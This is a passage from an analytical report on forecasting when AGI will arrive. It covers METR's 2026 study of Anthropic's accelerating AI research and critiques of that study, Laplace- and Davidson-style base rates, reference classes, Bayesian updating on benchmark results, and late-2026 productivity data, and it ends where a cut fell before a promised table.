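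The theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every possible pattern of behaviour. A conclusion about AGI also requires the premise that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst patterns. Michael Guerzhoy disputes this premise in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), arguing that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in tendencies of particular learning systems, which may suit human behaviour well. Similarly, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is intractable in the worst case, yet computers have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of real cities.

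Language models also give human-like replies far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues regard such systems as "decoys" that fall well short of human cognition. Their theorem concerns how the computation needed for learning grows with complexity, so it doesn't rule out partial success. It therefore doesn't show how far learning from data can go, and it provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive.

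### The record of "AI can't do this"

AI has done many tasks that critics said were out of its reach. Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve school competition problems in 2024, yet one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. People infer from such cases that today's failures will soon disappear too. This is another induction, and it relies on a biased sample.

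A failed prediction about what AI can't do makes a better story than one that still holds, so lists of these predictions can make critics seem wrong more often than they were. Suppose critics made 100 such claims and AI has overturned 60. If writers recall 90% of the overturned claims but only 20% of the others, their lists will contain 54 overturned claims and 8 that still stand. The critics would seem to have been wrong 87% of the time instead of 60%. Many of the claims also have no date, so events can refute them but never confirm them.

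Some failures have lasted. Bar-Hillel's obstacle to machine translation remained for decades, and Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that AI was still remarkably bad at writing, although text was the first thing language models learned to produce.

AI can also succeed at a task without the ability that critics thought it required. Chess once seemed to need general intelligence, but Deep Blue won by searching through moves. Past successes are therefore better evidence that AI will manage a particular task than that it will gain the ability the task seemed to require. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz warns that anyone who gives a fixed list of what AI will do is starting from a bad premise. Past successes support his warning and give good reason to doubt any particular limit, but they don't give reason to expect AGI by a particular year.

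Dated predictions avoid much of this bias. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year. Erdil also expects it to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating the games would weaken the argument about learning from few examples if the games were new to the model, and folding laundry at that speed would weaken LeCun's argument.

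### How long would a new method take?

Even if AGI needs a new method, researchers may find it soon. Demski notes that AI companies changed their methods substantially twice in two years, with chat training in November 2022 and reasoning training in September 2024. If scaling stopped working, companies would also have strong reasons to move researchers and computing power to finding an alternative. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel that somebody could have invented the transformer in 2015 rather than 2017. If other useful ideas are similarly overdue, AI systems that are good at combining known ideas may find them quickly.

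In 2025, Patel drew a less hopeful lesson from the same history. Companies took about two years after GPT-4 to get reasoning training working, even though it looked simple in hindsight.

The number of missing ideas matters as much as the speed of finding them. Counting the transformer, chat training and reasoning training gives three major new methods in the nine years since 2017, or one every three years. If breakthroughs arrive at random at that average rate, and each one supplies something AGI needs, the chances of finding enough of them are:

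| Missing ideas | Found within three years | Found within six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% |

If AI doubled the rate of breakthroughs, the six-year figures would apply to the next three years. Someone can therefore accept Patel's original diagnosis and still expect AGI by 2030 if they think only learning on the job is missing. But anyone who agrees with Benson-Tilsen that many ideas are missing should expect a much longer wait, even with faster research.

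A system built with a new method might also have to be used for a while before it could do most jobs. Even if it learned as efficiently as a person, it would need practice, and AI companies have little data on many jobs. But Patel pointed out in 2025 that copies of such a system could pool what they learned, so one model could in effect learn every job at once.

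## What explains the faster progress since late 2025

How soon AI gains the abilities it lacks depends partly on how much it is speeding up AI research. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. METR established that Anthropic's progress had sped up, then looked for the cause by ruling out other explanations. This reasoning is abduction, and METR wrote out more of the steps than most people who argue this way about AI.

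### How much faster?

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

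In Peirce's schema, abduction starts from a surprising fact, and the faster progress since late 2025 surprised many people. METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a survey in which experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple its pace by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

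The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

It is also unclear whether progress has sped up lastingly or just jumped once. Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, scored far above the earlier trend, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump. Toby Ord makes a similar argument, reported by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and after allowing for that, Ord estimates that progress sped up by a factor of about 1.4.

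METR had scores that outsiders lacked, for three more models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. These scores made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. According to Infobae, METR's estimate is also higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes new unreleased models.

### Ruling out other causes

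The cause of the acceleration must be something that changed. Anthropic's training runs were already growing before October 2025, so they could explain it only if they began growing faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training runs was not the cause.

A later statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, fits this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. But Mythos could be an exception, and Ord's argument requires only that it is one.

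A burst of hiring, a large batch of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, METR thinks none of these can explain why it has lasted. This is convincing for a single breakthrough or batch of data, since either would raise the scores once and then leave progress at its old rate. It is less convincing for hiring, because a company can keep hiring faster for a year. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR saw data on staff numbers, but the public can't see how it weighed that data.

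After eliminating other explanations, METR judged that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. METR called this figure very uncertain. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

METR also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports this. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which the company attributes the gains it can identify to human research and says it confirmed this by interviewing the people involved. METR's explanation is therefore that something else started the acceleration and AI later became its main cause. If the rate has been about double throughout, the first causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew. Alternatively, the acceleration may have been increasing, and METR did see signs that some growth rates had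 risen again recently.

### The evidence METR could publish

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI lets them try many more experiments. They used to skip some because each idea took a day or two to program. 80,000 Hours also points out that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. This timing is weaker evidence of AI's role than it looks, because METR thinks other causes mattered a great deal in those first months.

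Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI's role grew during 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

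The most dramatic figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, in which staff voted with emoji. In October they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

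METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing, and had cited research showing that accurate answers of this kind are hard to get. Personal productivity also differs from the company's rate of progress, since experiments still take time to run.

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, first set out to test METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. About two weeks later he had changed his mind about the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, shows what large productivity gains would imply, using a model by Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

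rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI makes every researcher work seven times as fast, the figure Tadepalli used earlier to attribute the acceleration to AI, then it multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Anthropic could then lose 91% of its computing power for research and still progress as fast as it would without the AI, since 0.09^0.45 is about 1/2.9. A similar calculation implies that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

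When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this type, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. In the same model, this means AI makes the researchers about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect at Anthropic to be slightly larger.

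The two surveys used different baselines. Anthropic's staff compared working with AI to working without it, while OpenAI's staff compared the latest AI with a model from late 2025. OpenAI's question is more relevant to an acceleration that began in October 2025, because the earlier rate of progress already includes any help AI was giving by then. However, the answers come from a different company.

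### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as a cause, but its published findings don't rule out faster growth in the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very likely increased its computing power for experiments faster than before, because a company has good reason to let its researchers run more experiments when they become more productive.

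*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates how much of the acceleration would then be due to AI and how much to computing power. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also multiplies its computing power for research by K, software progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. The researchers' higher productivity accounts for 55% of that gain (in logarithms) and the added computing power for 45%. Of the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, 44 percentage points would therefore be due to AI and 36 to computing power.

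Growth in computing power also lowers the productivity gain needed to explain the faster progress. For software progress to become 1.7 times as fast with no extra computing power, researchers would have to be 2.6 times as productive. If computing power rises by the same factor as productivity, they would only have to be 1.7 times as productive.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic can keep buying computing power at the same price. If it had to pay much more for scarce chips, or take them from paying customers, it would have added less computing power, and AI would account for more of the faster progress. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of computing power rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Anthropic's internal records would show whether it made the increase at all, but it has not published the figures.

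Tadepalli's explanation also conflicts with METR's less than the percentages suggest. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the productivity gain nor the extra computing power. Separating the two still matters for forecasts, because better models can raise productivity further while the supply of chips is limited. A forecaster who credits AI with all of the acceleration will expect too much from the next model if it comes without extra chips.

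### Spending and catching up

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have raised a broader explanation, which is growth in spending and other inputs. Revenue figures offer some support, since revenue can pay for chips, staff and data. Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

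But the combined figure accelerated largely because Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total. Because Anthropic's own growth was steady, it does little to explain a change in the company's rate of progress. Its spending could still have changed when its revenue growth did not, for example if investors supplied more money or the company moved chips from customers to research.

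Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Slower earlier progress at Anthropic would produce this difference. Suppose models across the industry gained 10 points a year on the index before October 2025 and 14 points a year afterwards, a speed-up of 1.4. If Anthropic's models used to gain only 7.4 points a year and now also gain 14, Anthropic's speed-up is 1.9, even though its models are now improving no faster than the industry as a whole.

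METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high. Alternatively, it suggests, Anthropic's models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models. Catching up can't explain the remaining 1.4, because that figure is for the industry as a whole.

### Google DeepMind's different result

If AI's help is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, other companies that rely on AI to a similar degree should be speeding up too. Google DeepMind reported that its progress was not speeding up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model did score above the trend, but DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

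This shows that AI can write most of a company's code without a measurable change in the company's rate of progress. It doesn't refute METR's explanation, because DeepMind may have handed over less of the work to AI. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes. Anthropic's 26% measures something different, so we can't tell from the two figures which company had automated more.

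Tadepalli goes further, arguing that AI's contribution to research does not yet determine which company is ahead. If it did, a company without an acceleration should have fallen further behind. Instead, DeepMind's newer models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, have done very well on benchmarks, and the gap between the companies' public models has narrowed. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's unreleased models are probably still weaker than its rivals'. DeepMind could also have used Google's computing power to make up for its lack of automation.

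DeepMind's position has since become less clear. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). AI's contribution may have grown since the October report. Or it may have made up for a slowdown in something else, in which case AI could be a major factor in progress without making progress faster. The October report is better evidence about the rate of progress because it rests on a measured index, but it doesn't cover later models.

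### What the redactions do to the argument

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

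METR saw data about Anthropic that readers can't see, so readers have to rely mostly on METR's conclusion. How much that conclusion should count depends on how much more likely METR would be to reach it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose METR would conclude that AI was the main cause 80% of the time if it was, and 30% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 2.7, which takes a reader from even odds to 73%. METR's conclusion can't justify more confidence than that, even though the hidden data may be much stronger evidence.

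There are good reasons to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic and controlled its own conclusions, and its team had not expected a large acceleration. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out in reply to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. But METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. METR also disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

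Redaction most weakens the steps that rule out other explanations. An abduction is only as good as its list of candidate explanations, and outsiders often add one that the investigators missed. Tadepalli added computing power for experiments, but he couldn't look up what Anthropic did, so he had to argue from what a sensible company would do.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated only that AI research had sped up by less than a factor of two. Working from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by July. Both descriptions of the speed-up were accurate, but without the withheld figure, most readers would have taken "less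 than two" to mean that the threshold was some way off.

Anthropic later showed investors a chart of its improving training efficiency with no numbers on the vertical axis. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company in September, reads the curve as faster than exponential. This reading could be right even without the numbers, because on a logarithmic axis, comparing the slope at two dates is enough to show whether progress has sped up. The footnote is a bigger problem, because it says the points' positions are internal approximations for illustration only. Omar Khattab of MIT thinks this makes the chart meaningless, while a former Anthropic employee calls it standard legal wording. Outsiders can't determine who is right without the underlying figures.

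### From AI research to all cognitive work

METR's conclusions concern well-specified tasks at one AI company. Even if AI was the main cause of the whole acceleration, that is evidence only about how far AI can automate AI research. The AI Futures Project still relied on METR's estimate when it gave a 35–65% chance that top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

Tadepalli objects that this forecast needs a further premise. In the AI Futures Model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI is another milestone in AI research, so anything that speeds up research brings both closer. People who expect AGI much later usually reject this because they think the step depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data on other kinds of work. METR's report contains no evidence on this disagreement. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck in hard-to-score work plausible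 but doesn't claim to have settled the question.

The modellers' assumption has a reasonable basis, because making AI good at law or management is itself a problem for AI researchers, who can look for methods that learn from fewer examples or build better training tasks. AI that is superhuman at AI research should solve this problem faster than people would. The argument works well if AI lacks the right method, but less well if it lacks experience that takes time to collect.

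Suppose that closing the gap would take human researchers five years. If all five years are research and AI does research 20 times as fast, the gap closes in three months. If one of those years is spent collecting data, and AI can't speed up the collection, closing the gap takes more than 14 months, 12 of them spent collecting data.

The chance of reaching TED-AI by a given date through this route is the chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives early enough, multiplied by the chance that TED-AI then follows in time. METR's findings are evidence about the first number. If they raise it from 30% to 60%, someone who puts the second number at 80% should raise their overall estimate from 24% to 48%, while someone who puts it at 10% should go from 3% to 6%. The more skeptical person would need evidence from outside AI research to go much higher, such as an automated researcher finding a method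 that lets a model learn an unfamiliar job in weeks.

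## Base rates and how far new evidence should move them

Two people can accept all of METR's findings about Anthropic and still disagree widely about AGI because they started from different probabilities. A forecaster can choose a starting probability without a theory of AI by taking a base rate from how long people have tried to build AGI without success, or from how often comparable projects have succeeded. The forecaster then adjusts it up or down based on evidence about current systems.

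### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect of an event when only its past record is known. Applied to AGI, the rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset any chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance of failing again next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the year after that (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Most of the terms cancel when multiplied, so the chance of at least one success in the next m years is:

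P = m / (n + m + 1)

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2026, that makes 70 years without AGI, which gives a 10/81 chance, or 12%, of AGI in the next ten years. (Lindy's law gives almost the same figure if the "trend" is the absence of AGI.) But a forecaster could also start counting in 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests. That makes only 14 years without AGI, and the chance becomes 10/25, or 40%.

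Laplace illustrated his rule of succession with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given 1,826,213 earlier sunrises. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he immediately warned that the answer holds only for someone who knows nothing about why the sun rises. Many readers ignored the warning and dismissed the rule as absurd.

For AGI, the rule also gives implausibly high starting probabilities. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that under this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Anyone who knows that ambitious research takes a long time would have started much lower.

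### Davidson's generalisation

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, turned the rule's hidden assumptions into four inputs that a forecaster can choose. They are the start date, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and a number that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. At Davidson's preferred setting for the last of these, and with a first-trial chance of 1/N, the formula becomes:

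P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table applies the formula to the ten years after 2026. Davidson's own late start date is 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Clock starts in 1956 | Clock starts in 2000 | Clock starts in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 27% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 8% | 12% | 14% |
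| 1/100 | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Davidson favours a chance of between 1/1000 and 1/100 that AGI would arrive in the first year of research, with 1/300 as a central estimate. In that range the start date hardly matters, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 70 years of failure. If the first-year chance is 1/300, 70 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1/370. The long history of failure is therefore a weak argument against AGI arriving soon, and a very low base rate mostly reflects the forecaster's initial belief that AGI was very hard.

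Changing the definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system as one trial. If that computation grows fourfold in a year, the year contains about 139 trials. In 2021, this definition raised the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%. Davidson averaged over several versions of the model and settled on 8%, but considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

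A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, calls the method useless because there was never a clear-cut "first trial" at AGI. Davidson's report argues that the trials need not be real, because they are a convenient way to spread belief over how much total effort AGI might take, and that other ways give similar results if the inputs are similar. That seems right mathematically, but it leaves the forecaster with a number that is very hard to judge.

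The method also doesn't account for how capable current systems are. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made the near-term figures too high, since AI was then far from general. By late 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low. Sarma and colleagues value the method mainly as a check on more detailed models, which may all share the same errors.

### The reference class problem

In 1949, Hans Reichenbach described the difficulty of choosing a base rate. To give a single event a probability, we first have to place it in a class of similar events, and it belongs to many classes with different rates. The coming decade is the eighth of AI research and the second of modern deep learning. Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance of AGI in that decade if we count from the start of AI research, and 40% if we count from the start of modern deep learning.

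*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek to separate two versions of the reference class problem. One is whether the event has a single true probability, and the other is how a person should choose the class. The paper argues that neither is really a problem, because the right choice depends on the forecaster's goal. This works when goals differ, as they do for a doctor and an insurer assessing the same patient, but it doesn't help two people who both want to know whether AGI will arrive by 2036.

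Statistics can't settle their disagreement about which reference class to use either, because the first arrival of AGI is a single event. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making a great many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for an individual case.

Davidson's practical answer is to use several classes and weigh them by relevance:

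| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | The examples are successes |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Nobody knows how many will succeed |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | There have been perhaps two |
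| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Proving a conjecture may be nothing like building AGI |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant. Its 11 examples took a median of 75 years to succeed, so a field that has worked for 70 years would be close to the median. But the examples leave out projects that never succeeded, which is why the cautious estimate is so much lower than the optimistic one. Davidson considers the conjectures the least relevant, though they have the best data.

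### AI as a normal technology

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about whether AGI will transform society are mostly about the history of technology, and less about AI itself. The best-known choice of a historical reference class supports this claim. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect AI's transformative effects to take decades.

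In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that capabilities first have to become products, then people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can only happen so fast, and better models don't remove the limits on the later stages. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss the fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because people trying a new app out of curiosity tell us little about how soon anyone will reorganise their work around it.

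This class gives a base rate for the economic effects of AI, not for when a company will first build AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor say these effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing fast. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reads Narayanan as expecting something very like AGI within the next few decades, and questions whether "normal" is the right word for that. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI able to improve itself is a long way off, but admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives. That admission matters more after METR's findings at Anthropic than it did in 2025.

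A forecaster who takes base rates from past technologies must still choose which ones to use. Krugman accepts electrification as a good precedent for a delayed payoff, but wants to give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which didn't depend on radical new technology, and the information technology boom, which faded disappointingly early. A forecaster who considers only electrification will expect large gains after a long wait, while the information technology boom suggests smaller gains that don't last.

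The IMF (2025) notes in its magazine that railways, steam power and computers raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI, so the excitement does not set AI apart either.

### The predictions of Simon and Minsky

Another obvious reference class is earlier forecasts of AI, which have a poor reputation. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1960 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 had moved the date to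 about 1994, give or take ten years.

Some of the quotations are less damning in context. Simon also expected people to keep many jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed the most extreme prediction, that a machine would match an average human within three to eight years, to Minsky. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

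The field was more divided than the forecasts of its famous members suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. But more than half expected it by 2022. After about 1973, few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect, so the joke that experts have always predicted AGI in 20 years isn't true.

Until AGI exists, every forecast of its arrival whose date has passed must have failed. That would be true whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2128, so we can't use the record of failure to judge which is more likely, or to conclude that today's forecasts will fail too.

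The reasons for the failures are more informative. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the early researchers believed that understanding the essence of great chess playing would reveal the core of human intellect. In this report's terms, they had a bad bridge premise. People who now infer general ability from AI's mathematical results may be making the same mistake, though language models already do far more kinds of work than any chess program.

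The failed forecasts are also a reason to give wide ranges. Good's "1994 ± 10" was far too narrow. John McCarthy, a co-founder of the field, said in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take five to 500 years. That range is still consistent with events, but it is too wide to be of much use.

Other forecasts have done better. Narayanan and Kapoor call Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 technical predictions for the years to 2026 "eerily accurate", although his predictions about social effects were not. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, admits to thinking in the 2010s that staking a career on AI was a bad bet, but those bets succeeded spectacularly. By contrast, Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

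Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that many long-range forecasts are too vague to score, so counting the hits and misses among past forecasts wouldn't produce a reliable success rate. Simon's 1957 prediction of general machine ability "in a visible future," for example, gave no date.

### Working an update

Suppose a forecaster starts with the 12% chance of AGI within ten years given by Laplace's rule, and then AI solves a benchmark designed to be hard for it. For example, AI scores on the second version of the ARC-AGI puzzles rose from under 5% to 85% in 11 months.

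An enthusiast might say that such fast progress had an 80% chance of happening if AGI was coming within ten years and a 20% chance if it wasn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the prior odds of 12:88 by 4 to get 48:88, a probability of about 35%.

A sceptic might reply that developers can train for any puzzle format once they know it, so the benchmark was likely to be beaten whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the chance of that was 80% if the hypothesis is true and 70% if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.14 and the probability of the hypothesis rises only to 13%.

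| Starting probability | After the enthusiast's update (ratio 4) | After the sceptic's update (ratio 1.14) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11% | 3.4% |
| 12% | 35% | 13% |
| 40% | 73% | 43% |

The two agree about what the model did, and mostly agree about what would happen if AGI were near, but they disagree about how likely the result would be if AGI were far away. They could settle this by looking at past cases, such as how often models quickly reached high scores on benchmarks at times when nobody now thinks AGI was close, or by testing the same model on a puzzle format that no developer has seen.

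Assigning a likelihood ratio to one outcome also commits a person to a view of the opposite outcome. If AI systems had failed the benchmark, the enthusiast's figures would have given a ratio of 20% to 80%, or 1/4, and the probability should have dropped from 12% to 3%. Someone who would have left their estimate unchanged after that failure cannot justify a ratio of 4 for the success.

After GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, many readers moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis about slow AI adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because the thesis doesn't predict whether model releases will be good or bad. They added that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either.

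### Errors that inflate an update

Counting related results as independent evidence exaggerates how much they should change a forecast. If an enthusiast starts with a 12% probability that AGI is near and multiplies the odds by 4 for each of five hard benchmarks that AI solves, the odds rise by a factor of 1,024 and the probability reaches 99%. But one new training method may have been enough to solve all five. Once the first has been solved, the others might each have a 95% chance of being solved if AGI is near and 90% if it isn't. The first result still multiplies the odds by 4, but the other four together multiply them by only 1.24, so the probability ends at 40%. Sceptics make the same mistake when they count ten failures as separate evidence even though all ten come from a model's poor memory.

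The starting figure can introduce another kind of double counting. People choose 2012 as the starting year because deep learning turned out to work so well. Someone who begins at 40% for that reason, and then raises the figure because deep learning has solved a benchmark, has used some of the same evidence twice.

Suppose companies try their models on 20 famous problems, and each has a 20% chance of being solved even if AGI is far off. The chance that at least one is solved is 1 − 0.8^20, or 99%. News that AI has solved "a famous problem" is therefore almost certain whether AGI is near or far off, and should barely change anyone's estimate of which is true. News that AI solved 16 of the 20 would be strong evidence, but readers can learn this only if the companies also report their failures.

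Learning how a system succeeded can legitimately lower a likelihood ratio, as Deep Blue's reliance on search did for chess. But looking for such explanations only after unwelcome results biases the estimate. Suppose someone gives AGI a 12% probability and accepts the enthusiast's likelihoods before a benchmark test. If AI fails the benchmark, they drop to 3%. If it passes, they switch to the sceptic's ratio and rise only to 13%. They had given AI a 27% chance of passing, so before seeing the result they can expect their probability to fall to about 6% on average. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they respond to a missed date by adopting an easier definition of AGI. Writing down the ratios for both outcomes in advance prevents both mistakes.

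### The economy in late 2026

Economic figures have the advantage as a test of AI progress that no developer can train a model to raise them, but they reflect the use of AI, which may lag far behind its abilities.

American productivity is the usual example. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but only 2.1% over the whole year. Single quarters are very noisy. RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) reported a rate of 4.9% for the same quarter of 2025, but Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish report on the official revisions, puts growth for that year at 2.3%. Growth in 2024 was 3.2%. Productivity has grown faster since the end of 2019 than in the 12 years before, but the faster period began well before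 language models were useful. There is no sign of an acceleration in 2026.

How much this counts against AGI depends on how long adoption takes. In *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau summarises the economic historian Paul David's 1990 explanation that electricity took so long to raise productivity because factories had to reorganise around it first. Suppose the chance of seeing no acceleration is 85% if AGI is not coming within five years. The table shows how seeing no acceleration would change the estimate of someone who starts at 20% for AGI within five years.

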